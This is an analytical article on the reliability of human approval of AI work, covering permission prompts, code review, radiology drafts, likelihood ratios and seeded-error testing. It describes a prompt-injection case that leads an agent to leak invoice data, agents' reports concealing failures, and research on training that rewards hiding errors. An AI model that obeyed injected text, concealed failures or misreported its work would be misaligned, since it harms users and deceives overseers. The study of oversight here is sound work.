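# How far human approval of AI work can be trusted when the reviewer's evidence is partial or unreliable

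## Where people approve AI work and what they are shown

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) often require a person, the reviewer, to approve its work before it takes effect. That work may be a command, a software change, a draft diagnosis or an analysis. Approval is meant to let sound work through and stop unsound work. Whether work is sound depends on the facts of the case, not on what the reviewer saw.

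The usual name for this arrangement, "human in the loop", covers several different jobs. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists seven, from setting the goal and approving a plan to inspecting the finished product and investigating an incident afterwards. Approval is the part of this work that ends in a yes or a no. People who work with AI agents now do it daily. Agents are programs in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with tools such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, cite a 2025 survey in which 31% of software developers reported using agents, and a smaller survey from April 2026 in which 59% did.

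### Four common approvals

In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, stops before certain actions and displays a permission prompt. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the agent wants to run a project's tests. The prompt gives the command, npm test, with a few words about its purpose and a notice that the developer has to approve it. The developer can approve the command, approve it and skip the prompt for similar commands in future, switch to an automated mode that does the checking, or refuse. The prompt doesn't show what the command will do. The command npm test runs whatever script the project stores under the name "test", and the prompt would look the same if the agent had rewritten that script ten minutes earlier. The prompt also omits what the agent read and did before making the request.

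AI agents take many actions without asking anyone for approval. Claude Code, for example, runs a built-in set of read-only commands without a prompt. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that from August an automated check would replace permission prompts by default on several subscription plans, partly because users were approving 97% of them. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026, and four of them asked the user to approve individual actions at least some of the time. The exception was a ChatGPT mode in which the model controls a remote browser, for which they found no way to set permissions. When an AI reviewer decided in the user's place, the user could see and control little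 of how it decided.

Code changes come up for approval after the work is finished. The agent opens a pull request, a proposal to merge a set of edits into a project's shared code. The reviewer sees a description, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code (the diff) and usually the results of automated tests. Some projects require a set number of approvals before a merge. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the person who requested the work from GitHub's Copilot agent cannot give one of the required approvals.

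*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) opens with a reviewer looking at a compact diff whose tests have passed. The reviewer may still not know whether the tests exercised the behaviour that matters, or whether a second run would have come out the same way. The diff also doesn't show the commands the agent ran while writing the code, one of which may have deleted data or exposed a password without leaving any trace in the result. Developers seem to review an agent's actions less closely than its code. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers, and of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review.

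In medicine, reviewers tend to have more of the primary evidence. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied radiologists in a twelve-hospital system where a model drafted a report within seconds of each X-ray. The radiologist, who had the image and the patient's history, edited the draft and signed it. Across 11,980 X-rays, documentation took an average of 160 seconds with the drafts, compared with 189 seconds without them. Other radiologists rated 800 reports without knowing which had begun as AI drafts, and found no difference in clinical accuracy.

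The radiologist cannot see how firmly the image supports a given sentence of the draft. The model used the current X-ray, one earlier study and a few lines of clinical data. Huang and colleagues also tested an alert system, built on the drafts, for unexpected pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). It missed nine cases that had led to a call to the clinical team. In eight of them, the radiologist had described the finding as small, suspected or uncertain, while the draft stated that there was no significant pneumothorax. Similarly, a teacher who confirms a machine's grade for an essay can read the essay but may not see the grounds for the grade.

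A single approval to release a new model covers everything the model will go on to produce. Managers at the developer, or officials at a regulator, see test scores, accuracy on past cases and perhaps reports from people who tried to make the model misbehave, but they cannot see how it will behave in uses nobody tried. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents will always have untested uses. Developers build agents to work in many settings without step-by-step instructions, so no one can list beforehand every sequence of actions they might take.

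### The invoice example

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a small case that illustrates most of the difficulty. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only summary totals. While doing this, the agent reads a vendor note in which someone has planted instructions. This is called prompt injection, and it works because language models do not reliably separate the text they process from the instructions they follow. The agent then copies raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv and asks for permission to send it to the auditor.

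The agent has permission to use the tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and report.csv is an ordinary file name, so the user approves the request. The auditor then receives data that the user meant to withhold.

The problem lies in how the file, the rows and the user's original restriction relate to one another, and the prompt shows only the last step, so reading it more carefully would not have helped. A user who opened the file would find rows where there should be totals, but nothing in the request gives a reason to open it. Hossain and colleagues, who later tested reviewers on cases like this one, call it a cumulative authorization failure, in which each action is permissible on its own but together they do what the user ruled out. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle such permissions, makes the related recommendation that tools distinguish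 what an agent is technically allowed to do from what the user intended.

### The parts of an approval

An approval involves an item, some evidence about it, a decision, and people who later rely on that decision. In the invoice case, the item is the transfer of a particular file to a particular person. The evidence is the tool, the recipient and the file name, and the decision is the user's approval. The people who rely on it include the user's employer and the suppliers whose invoices are in the file, none of whom saw the prompt.

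The file or the recipient may change between approval and sending, so that the reviewer has approved something different from what goes out. Hossain and colleagues therefore want any such change to trigger a fresh check. The reviewer also has to decide while refusal can still make a difference. If an agent has already done something irreversible before it asks, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls the exchange "notification rather than control". The people who rely on an approval often had no part in it. Other clinicians treat a patient on the basis of the signed X-ray report, and most people who run a piece of software have never seen the pull requests behind it.

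The evidence deserves the most attention because it is the reviewer's only link to the facts. Model evidence means whatever the reviewer sees about an item or the system behind it. It can come from the system's own account, a record of what the system did, a check by someone else, or the system's past performance.

An agent's own account of its work includes the pull request description, the summary at the end of a task and any explanation it gives for a choice. This account is the easiest evidence to read and often the only part written for a human reader. But it comes from the same process that the reviewer is trying to judge, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' reports concealed their failures.

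Records made by other software do not depend on the agent's description of events. GitHub keeps session logs for its coding agent, which users can consult to understand the agent's approach, according to GitHub's *Using the Copilot coding agent logs*. A log of the invoice task would include the step that put raw rows into report.csv. But according to Mitchell and colleagues, an overseer would have to follow, among other things, the agent's written reasoning, the tools it selects, the inputs it passes to them, its plans and its exchanges with other components, all of which are dense and arrive faster than anyone can read.

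A check by someone else might be a second radiologist's reading or a test suite that the project's maintainers wrote before the agent started work. Its value depends on how independent it is. If the agent wrote both the code and the tests, a passing result is closer to the agent's own account of its work than it looks.

Evidence of past performance describes a system in general and only indirectly the item under review, and there is often little of it. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised 168 medical devices with machine learning in 2024. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, fewer than a fifth of them came with complete figures for sensitivity and specificity, the shares of ill and of healthy people whom a test classifies correctly. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports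 that most such devices are tested on the bench but never in the field. A doctor may therefore find no published error rate for patients like the one they are seeing.

### Partial and unreliable evidence

Evidence from any of these sources can be partial or unreliable. Partial evidence is accurate but leaves out facts that matter to the decision. The invoice prompt was partial even though the tool, recipient and file name it showed were all correct.

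Evidence is unreliable if it may be false, or if it would look much the same whether or not the work is sound. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests from five coding agents and scored 406 (1.7%) as poor matches. When they sorted mismatched descriptions by hand, the most common fault, at 45.4%, was claiming changes that were not in the code. Another 22% understated how much had changed, which makes them partial evidence.

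The 1.7% figure is rough. The automatic score behind it found only about 55% of the descriptions that human annotators judged misaligned, and about a quarter of the descriptions it flagged were false alarms. Still, outright mismatches seem to be uncommon. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions were generally coherent with the edits they described. Gong and colleagues also found that projects accepted only 28.3% of the poorly matched pull requests, against 80% of the rest. Reviewers may well notice many of the mismatches, though some of these pull requests may have failed for other reasons, such as being unfinished. A false description can still get past reviewers, because it can read just like a true one and a reviewer who has seen many true ones has little reason to check the next.

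### An older problem

Engineers knew this danger well before language models existed. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about chemical plants and flight decks. She observed that designers who distrust the human operator automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which is mainly monitoring the automatic system and taking control when it fails.

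Automation makes people worse at monitoring a system and taking over when it fails. Manual skill fades without practice, so an experienced operator may lose it after years of monitoring, yet taking over when something is already wrong requires more skill than usual. Operators also need time to build a sense of the plant's current state. Those who ran a process by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this. Bainbridge also cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Making operators keep a written log did not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

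Bainbridge criticised the practice of installing a computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, then asking the operator to confirm that it is deciding well. The operator cannot repeat the computer's reasoning in the time available and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. She concluded that if the computer is there because human judgement was inadequate, the person monitoring it "has been given an impossible task". Her remedies included regular practice on simulators, a period of hands-on control in each shift, and computers that reach their decisions by methods and at a pace the operator can follow, even if this makes them less efficient.

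Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents, claiming that long use erodes the skills needed to oversee them. Part of their evidence is preliminary, and the radiologists in Huang's study, who kept reading every image themselves, showed no loss of accuracy over five months. The operators Bainbridge described in 1983 had gauges and alarms to watch, but a person who supervises an agent often reads an account that the agent wrote.

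An approval records none of this history. If the suppliers in the invoice case had asked, they would have learned only that a person reviewed the transfer and agreed to it. A user would have given the same answer whether they weighed every word of that prompt or clicked without reading it. What, then, may others conclude from an approval?

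## What an approval tells those who rely on it, and how to measure it

An approval is evidence that an item is sound to the degree that the reviewer approves sound items more often than unsound ones. If a reviewer approves both equally often, people who rely on the approval learn nothing from it about the item. Most of the items such a reviewer approves may still be sound, but only because most of the items submitted for review were sound.

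### The likelihood ratio of approval

The likelihood ratio of approval expresses this comparison as one number. It is the share of sound items the reviewer approves divided by the share of unsound items the reviewer approves (the false approval rate).

The ratio comes from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Applied to an approval, the rule gives

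P(sound | approved) = P(approved | sound) × P(sound) / P(approved)

where the upright bar means "given that". The same equation holds with "unsound" in place of "sound". Dividing one equation by the other removes P(approved) and leaves

P(sound | approved) / P(unsound | approved) = [P(approved | sound) / P(approved | unsound)] × [P(sound) / P(unsound)]

After approval, the odds that an item is sound equal the odds before approval multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If the ratio is 1, the odds don't change.

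Suppose that 20 of 1,000 items are unsound, a base rate of 2%, and that two reviewers each go through all of them.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound items approved, of 980 | 931 (95%) | 882 (90%) |
| Unsound items approved, of 20 | 16 (80%) | 4 (20%) |
| Likelihood ratio of approval | 1.19 | 4.5 |
| Approval rate over all items | 94.7% | 88.6% |
| Unsound share of approved items | 1.7% | 0.45% |
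| Unsound share of rejected items | 7.5% | 14% |

Before review, the odds that an item is sound are 49 to 1. Reviewer A's approval raises them to about 58 to 1, and Reviewer B's to about 220 to 1. Relying on A's approvals is therefore little better than skipping the review, because 1.7% of the items A approves are unsound, compared with 2% of all items.

Readers can learn very little of this from the approval rate alone. A reviewer who approved 947 of the 1,000 items, as A did, might have rejected all 20 unsound ones along with 33 sound ones, or might have rejected 53 items at random. Similarly, if 3% of the permission requests in Claude Code were unsound, the users who approved 97% of them may have caught every unsound request or none.

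The ratio also has to be combined with the base rate. If 200 of the 1,000 items were unsound, 5.3% of the items that B approved would be unsound, a higher share than in the first batch before any review. A poor system's work that a good reviewer has approved can therefore be less likely to be sound than a good system's unchecked work.

A single ratio averages over many kinds of fault, so it can hide the kind that matters. In the invoice case, a user would see the same prompt whether report.csv held totals or raw rows. If the user decides from the prompt alone, the ratio for that fault is 1, even if the same user reliably refuses to send files to strangers.

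A reviewer's rejections can be informative even when their approvals are not. The strength of a rejection is the share of unsound items rejected divided by the share of sound items rejected. For Reviewer A this is 20% over 5%, or 4, so A's rejections deserve much more attention than A's approvals. A reviewer who objects only to glaring faults might reject one sound item in 1,000 and one unsound item in ten. About two in three of that reviewer's rejections would be correct, but the approvals would have a ratio of only 1.11.

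### Telling items apart and being ready to say yes

Reviewers can catch more unsound items by getting better at telling them from sound ones, or by rejecting more of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks such as finding weapons in X-ray images, measures these two effects separately. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it as a framework for studying how well people detect an AI system's errors.

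The theory assumes that examining an item leaves the reviewer with an impression of how faulty it looks, somewhere on a single scale. Unsound items look worse on average, but the two groups overlap, because some sound items look odd and some unsound ones look fine. The reviewer rejects anything beyond a certain point on the scale, the criterion. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups in standard deviations. Let H be the share of unsound items rejected, F the share of sound items rejected, and z the function that turns a share into a position on the normal curve. Then

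d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where a higher c means that the reviewer wants stronger signs of a fault before rejecting. Reviewer A has a d′ of 0.80 and a c of 1.24. Reviewer B has a d′ of 2.12 and a c of 0.22, so B is both the better judge and the readier to reject.

Suppose that a new interface puts a warning on every item, and A becomes wary enough to reject 80% of the unsound ones, as B does. If A's sensitivity has not changed, A will also reject about 52% of the sound ones. A's approvals would be stronger evidence of soundness than before, with a ratio of 2.4, but A would reject about 505 sound items, compared with B's 98. Reporting only the rise in catches from 20% to 80% would make it look as if the interface had improved A's judgment, when it had only made A more suspicious.

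Interfaces do move people's thresholds in this way. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some had no help, some received a yes-or-no recommendation from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence without a recommendation. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say a theme was present, while those who explored the evidence had about the same threshold as those with no help. Participants who knew more about such puzzles were better at telling true themes from false ones, but their thresholds were no different. This was a short word game with lay participants, so the size of the effect may not carry over to professional review, but it shows that two groups can be similarly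 accurate and make different mistakes.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested AI models as reviewers in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*. When they gave the reviewers structured but unchecked evidence about code changes, the reviewers caught more defective changes but also wrongly rejected more good ones. When they supplied results from running the official tests, five of six reviewers improved on both counts. People may respond differently, but they too should be assessed on whether both rates improve.

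People can be poor at detecting AI errors. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions about subjects such as skin cancer, faked videos and misleading headlines. When the AI contradicted a person's first judgement, people switched to its answer in 34% of cases if it was right and 20% if it was wrong. They were therefore 1.7 times as likely to switch to a right answer as to a wrong one, a likelihood ratio of 1.7. This ratio covers only disagreements, but those are the cases where a reviewer has a reason to check the answer again.

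d′ can mislead because its formula assumes that impressions of sound and unsound items are equally spread out. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) told 31 airport security officers to reject bags more readily. The officers' d′ fell, although their ability had presumably stayed the same. A likely reason is that some prohibited items are much harder to spot than others, which spreads out the impressions they make. Sterchi and colleagues recommend also reporting a second measure that allows for the unequal spread. Faults in AI work surely vary in difficulty too, so a published d′ should come with the two rates used to calculate it.

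### Seeded errors

Calculating any of these figures requires knowing which items were unsound, which nobody knows in ordinary work. One solution is to mix items with known faults into the real ones and count how many the reviewer catches. These seeded errors also give the reviewer enough unsound items to judge when real ones are rare. At a base rate of 2%, a reviewer would have to go through about 3,000 real items to meet 60 unsound ones.

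Even 60 seeded errors give only a rough estimate. A reviewer who catches 45 of them has a catch rate of 75%, give or take 11 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 60), the usual 95% margin), so the false approval rate is between 14% and 36%. If the same reviewer approves 90% of sound items, the likelihood ratio could be anything from 2.5 to 6.4. A reviewer who catches all 60 may still have a miss rate of about 5%, because someone who misses 5% of errors in the long run will catch 60 in a row about one time in twenty.

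Smaller tests leave much more uncertainty about the catch rate. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), an AI auditor detected 10 of 12 seeded defects, and the 95% interval for its catch rate ran from 55% to 95%.

A test also needs items that someone has verified to be sound. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), on tests of how well people work with AI, points out that if only the errors caught are scored, a candidate who objects to everything gets full marks. It proposes placing true but surprising statements among the false ones and counting objections to the true ones as mistakes. It also notes that with few errors per test, rates of 0 or 100% are common, and z is infinite for both. A standard correction adds half an item to the number caught and one to the total.

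*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) tested several AI models as reviewers of scientific code, and its results show why such tests need sound controls. The models caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 planted defects that reached them, and they rejected between 0 and 40 of 69 controls, which were changes with no planted defect. The three models that caught the most defects also rejected the most controls, so a ranking by catches alone would have favored the reviewers most prone to reject. But most of the objections to the controls named real weaknesses in the code or its tests, so a change with no planted defect may still be unsound.

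Researchers also seed errors to study people who work with agents. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), each participant used a coding agent on six small programming tasks, some with no defect, some with a silent defect and some with a blatant one. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, question the agent and run a set of checks before accepting the result. Because the defects vary in visibility, researchers can distinguish people who miss even blatant defects from those who miss only silent ones.

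### Threat image projection at airports

Airports have used seeded errors for many years. Their X-ray machines project stored images of guns, knives and bombs onto the images of passengers' bags, a practice known as threat image projection. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and learns at once whether the item was a projection. If it was, the screener looks at the bag again without it. Projections typically appear in 1% to 4% of bags. In the European Union, screeners whose catch rate falls below a set level must take further training. In Britain, the Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library software* lists the fictional threat images approved for aviation equipment.

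The best evidence on whether the scores measure real differences in skill comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), which analysed about 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. About 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people and the rest was chance. That is enough for a first indication of who is good and who is poor, but too little for decisions about someone's job. The number needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last, because average catch rates had climbed and most screeners scored near the top. A reliability of 0.9 would have required 728 projections per screener in the last half-year, which nobody reached.

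Screeners with higher projection scores did better in 1,184 covert tests, in which people carried real prohibited items through the checkpoint. The odds of passing a test rose by nearly half for each standard deviation in the score. But screeners found 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they found of the projected ones. The scores are therefore useful for ranking screeners but overstate how many real threats screeners would find.

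The system also measures only one of the two rates that a likelihood ratio requires. Buser and colleagues had no usable count of harmless bags that screeners wrongly stopped, because the machines recorded only total rejections, many of them for liquids or laptops that passengers had failed to unpack. Even with more than a million tests over four years, they could not determine how much a cleared bag differed in risk from an unscreened one.

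### Do seeded errors resemble real ones?

Part of the gap between projections and real items probably comes from how the projections look. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 such images. The screeners judged that 34% either contained visible artefacts, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, or showed something no attacker would do, such as laying a gun on top of a small purse. Screeners may learn to look for artefacts instead of weapons. They may also come to recognise particular images, which would raise their scores without improving security. Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise in scores came from such familiarity and how much from better screening. They advise replacing the easiest images once the average catch rate approaches 90%.

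When testers plant errors in AI work to measure its reviewers, the mix of error types may matter more than how the errors look. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI models and commercial AI review tools. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. A tester who plants only wrong numbers and broken functions could therefore report a high catch rate for reviewers who never notice what is missing. Nobody knows how Litvak's mix compares with the errors in real papers, and most tests with planted errors share that weakness. One remedy is to plant copies of faults that earlier reviews missed, though this leaves out faults that nobody has discovered.

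Seeding errors also changes how reviewers work. People are less likely to detect a target when targets are rare, and AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when an AI system seldom makes mistakes. Seeding makes errors more common, so reviewers may be more alert during a test than on an ordinary day. Airports count this as a benefit, and they seed all the time, so screeners have no unseeded days on which their attention could lapse. An organisation that tests its reviewers for one announced week a year may overestimate how well they perform during the rest of the year. Constant seeding also carries a risk, because a screener who learns that a suspicious shape was not a projected test image may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe.

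AI companies seem to have run no such test on their own staff, or at least published none, according to Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. Their employer, Apollo Research, has inserted failures into records of agents' work to see what the automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI miss, but nobody has reported a similar test of the people who review what those monitors flag. Pistillo and colleagues propose two measures. One is the share of seeded flaws, such as a code change that hides a way in for attackers, that gets past both the monitors and the people. The other is the share of deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents that managers reject when they decide, for example, whether to deploy a model. Besides airports, they cite as a precedent clinical laboratories in the United States, which must test samples whose results the regulator knows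 but the laboratory does not. They expect such tests to overstate real detection rates, because reviewers who suspect a test behave differently.

### Second reviews and later outcomes

Instead of seeding imitation errors, evaluators can look for real ones with a blind second review, in which another person judges the same item without knowing what the first reviewer decided. The sample has to include approved items, because checking only rejected ones cannot reveal a false approval. Finding a false approval takes many reviews when the first reviewer is good. A second reviewer would have to examine about 220 of Reviewer B's approvals to find an unsound one.

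The second reviewer may make the same mistake as the first. In their datasets, Berger and colleagues looked at cases in which the AI was wrong and one person, working without its advice, had disagreed with it. A second person, also working without its advice, gave the AI's wrong answer 53% of the time. Some cases mislead both people and machines, so two matching judgements are weaker evidence than two separate catch rates would suggest. In the invoice case, two reviewers who see only the prompt will both approve it. A second review measures the first one best when the second reviewer has more time or better evidence, such as the contents of the file.

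Later outcomes can reveal faults that every reviewer missed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record, for each piece of AI-generated research work, what kind of human review it had, how much AI assisted the reviewer, and which defects were found and when. A defect might be found during review, between review and use, or only in use. If it is found after review, the approval was false, and the delay indicates how long others relied on it.

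Outcomes arrive late and incompletely. A supplier may never learn that an auditor received its invoice rows, and a patient with a missed finding may go to another hospital. Rejected items usually have no outcome because nobody uses them, so outcome records don't show when a reviewer wrongly rejected sound work. The records can therefore set a lower limit on the number of false approvals but cannot supply the whole ratio. Reviewing a random sample of rejected items again would provide some of the missing data.

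### Two standards of success

A reviewer may be able to tell sound items from unsound ones and still add too little to be worth having. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), which tested physicians with a failing AI for heart sounds, offers two standards. Oversight may count as successful if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or if they do no worse than the person would have done unaided. The first standard matters where the AI could act without a reviewer, and the second where the work was already a person's job and the AI is supposed to help.

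*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, human-AI combinations outperformed people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but fell short of the better of the two, person or AI, working alone by 0.23. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

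When people alone did better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI did better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 relative to the AI alone. In one set of experiments, people sorting pictures of birds were right 81% of the time on their own, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In the same experiments, people alone were right 55% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

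These experiments mostly predate generative AI, but later ones show the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same three researchers, used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. Human-AI combinations outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combinations scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand, and results varied widely between experiments, so the averages predict little about any particular job. As AI systems overtake people at more tasks, though, more reviewers will be in the same position as the people who judged the hotel reviews.

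Accuracy alone undervalues a reviewer whose purpose is to prevent rare, serious mistakes. Using all 1,000 items in the earlier example without review would result in 20 wrong decisions. Reviewer B would make 102, refusing 98 sound items and approving 4 unsound ones, so even this good reviewer is less accurate than the AI alone. But B also stops 16 unsound items. The review is worthwhile if a wrongly approved item does more than about six times as much damage as a wrongly refused one (98 divided by 16). For Reviewer A, the figure is about twelve. A needless refusal of a test run delays a developer by a minute or two, while suppliers' invoices cannot be called back once the auditor has them.

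## Partial evidence: what is left out, and who chose to leave it out

Nothing in the invoice prompt suggested trouble. Whether that should have reassured the user depends on the reason. Perhaps no software recorded the relevant fact, the record was too long for anyone to read, or someone chose what the user would see. A reviewer should draw a different conclusion in each case, even though the screen looks the same.

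### What a reviewer can infer from silence

Silence, meaning that the reviewer sees no sign of a fault, also has a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of silence when the item is sound divided by the chance of silence when it is unsound. A ratio well above 1 makes silence reassuring, and a ratio below 1 makes it evidence that the item is unsound.

If nobody ever records a fact, its absence is equally likely for sound and unsound items, so the ratio is 1, as it was for the file's contents in the invoice case. An empty error log, however, is evidence that the work is sound, as long as the agent attempted the task and nothing kept errors out of the log.

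When there is too much to read, finding no sign of a fault is stronger evidence that there isn't one if the reviewer has read more. Suppose a fault leaves one telling line somewhere in a log of several thousand. A reviewer who reads a random tenth of the log will miss that line 90% of the time, so finding nothing is only 1.11 times as likely without the fault as with it (1 divided by 0.9). Reading a random half of the log raises this ratio to 2, and reading 95% raises it to 20. If the fault leaves ten scattered lines, reading a random tenth gives a ratio of about 2.9. But a reviewer who always reads just the summary and the last few lines learns almost nothing about faults that show up in the middle.

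When an agent reports only favorable test results, a missing result can be evidence that a change is unsound. Suppose an agent tests every code change it makes, and 90% of sound changes and 30% of unsound ones pass. It reports the result in the pull request only if the change passed. The result is then missing for 10% of sound changes and 70% of unsound ones. If 90% of all changes are sound, only 56% of those without a reported result are sound. If the result were missing because the test server was down, the chance that the change is sound would still be 90%.

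A vendor, the designer of an approval screen or an attacker may select the evidence. An agent's evidence can also be selective without anyone planning it, because training can favour whatever wins approval.

### How training on approval can reward hiding

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs and choose the better one, a second program learns to predict their choices, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce outputs that this program scores highly. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when the people comparing outputs see only part of what the model did.

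In their model, whatever actually happened, s, has a true value G(s). The reviewer sees an observation O(s), such as a log, and forms a belief B about what may have happened. The value as it appears to the reviewer is the average of the true values of all the possibilities s′, weighted by that belief:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

In a simplified case with invented numbers, an agent installs some software. Success is worth 10 and failure −5, and the agent can discard error messages before they reach the log. The reviewer sees only the log and believes that a clean one means success with probability 0.8, so they value any behavior that leaves a clean log at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7. The agent can also attach a long proof of success, which wastes reading time worth 2.

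| What happened | What the reviewer sees | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Clean log | 10 | 7 |
| Failure, errors discarded | Clean log | −5 | 7 |
| Failure, errors logged | Error messages | −5 | −5 |
| Success, with long proof | Pages of detail | 8 | 8 |

A hidden failure looks 12 points better to this reviewer than a visible one, so training on the reviewer's approval rewards the agent for hiding failures. It also rewards the agent for giving too much detail about its successes, since a success with proof looks better than one without.

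Lang and colleagues call these two faults deceptive inflation and overjustification, and define them through two errors. The overestimation error is the amount by which apparent value exceeds true value, or zero if it doesn't, and the underestimation error is the reverse. A policy, meaning an agent's settled way of choosing what to do, shows deceptive inflation relative to another policy if its average overestimation error is higher and it looks more valuable. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and its true value are both lower than the other policy's. They illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting going through last week's work. The supervisor learns more about that work, but they have no time left to discuss what to do next.

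Their main theorem compares a policy that is truly best with one that looks best to the reviewer, when neither is best in both senses. Relative to the truly best policy, the best-looking one must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof uses the fact that, for any policy, the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error equals apparent value minus true value. This difference is larger for the best-looking policy than for the truly best one, because the best-looking policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value. The best-looking policy must therefore have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

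The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The same events always produce the same observation.
- The observation depends only on what happened, and not on anything the agent tells the reviewer.
- The reviewer compares outputs by their expected value and picks the better-looking one with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the difference in apparent value and β measures how consistent the reviewer is.
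- Training has unlimited comparisons to learn from, and treats them as if the reviewer had seen everything.

Lang and colleagues think their account of how people choose is optimistic, and they expect real reviewers to cause problems at least as bad. The theorem doesn't quantify the lost value.

Making the reviewer more suspicious does not necessarily remove the incentive to hide failures. In the simplified case, the reviewer values a clean log at 15q − 5, where q is the probability the reviewer assigns to it meaning success. An open failure is worth −5, so hiding a failure is advantageous whenever q is above zero, even if the reviewer thinks only one clean log in ten means success. To remove the incentive, the reviewer has to count a hidden failure as worse than an open one.

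Lang and colleagues build such a penalty into their example, in which an agent installs Nvidia's CUDA software. The penalty is 5 for an open failure and 5 + r for a hidden one. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the reviewer thinks the agent either hid a failure or skipped the step, which has no penalty. The reviewer will rate a log that hides a failure above one that shows it whenever they think the probability of hiding is below 5 / (5 + r). If r is 5, they must think hiding is at least 50% likely to deter it. In simulations with an artificial reviewer, the trained agent stopped hiding errors exactly where this formula predicts.

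In some cases, training won't favour the best action however the reviewer judges the evidence. Lang and colleagues describe a choice between three actions, two of which usually look identical to the reviewer. The better of those two is the best of all three, but it occasionally produces the same visible result as the third. If the reviewer prefers the appearance the two usually share, training favours the worse of them, because it produces that appearance every time. If the reviewer prefers the third action's appearance, training favours the third action.

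However, Lang and colleagues prove that a reviewer who knew the agent's policy, understood the environment and reasoned perfectly would not be misled on average. Suppose 60% of installations in the simplified case succeed and the agent discards every error. This reviewer knows the log will always be clean, so values a clean log at 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4, which is the true average. An agent that logged its errors would also average 4, so hiding them does not raise the agent's average.

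Lang and colleagues call these conditions unrealistic. Training also keeps changing the policy, so the reviewer would have to keep updating their knowledge of it. Even a reviewer who met the conditions would be right on average but unable to tell a success from a hidden failure, because a clean log is equally likely after either.

### Reviewers of models trained on approval

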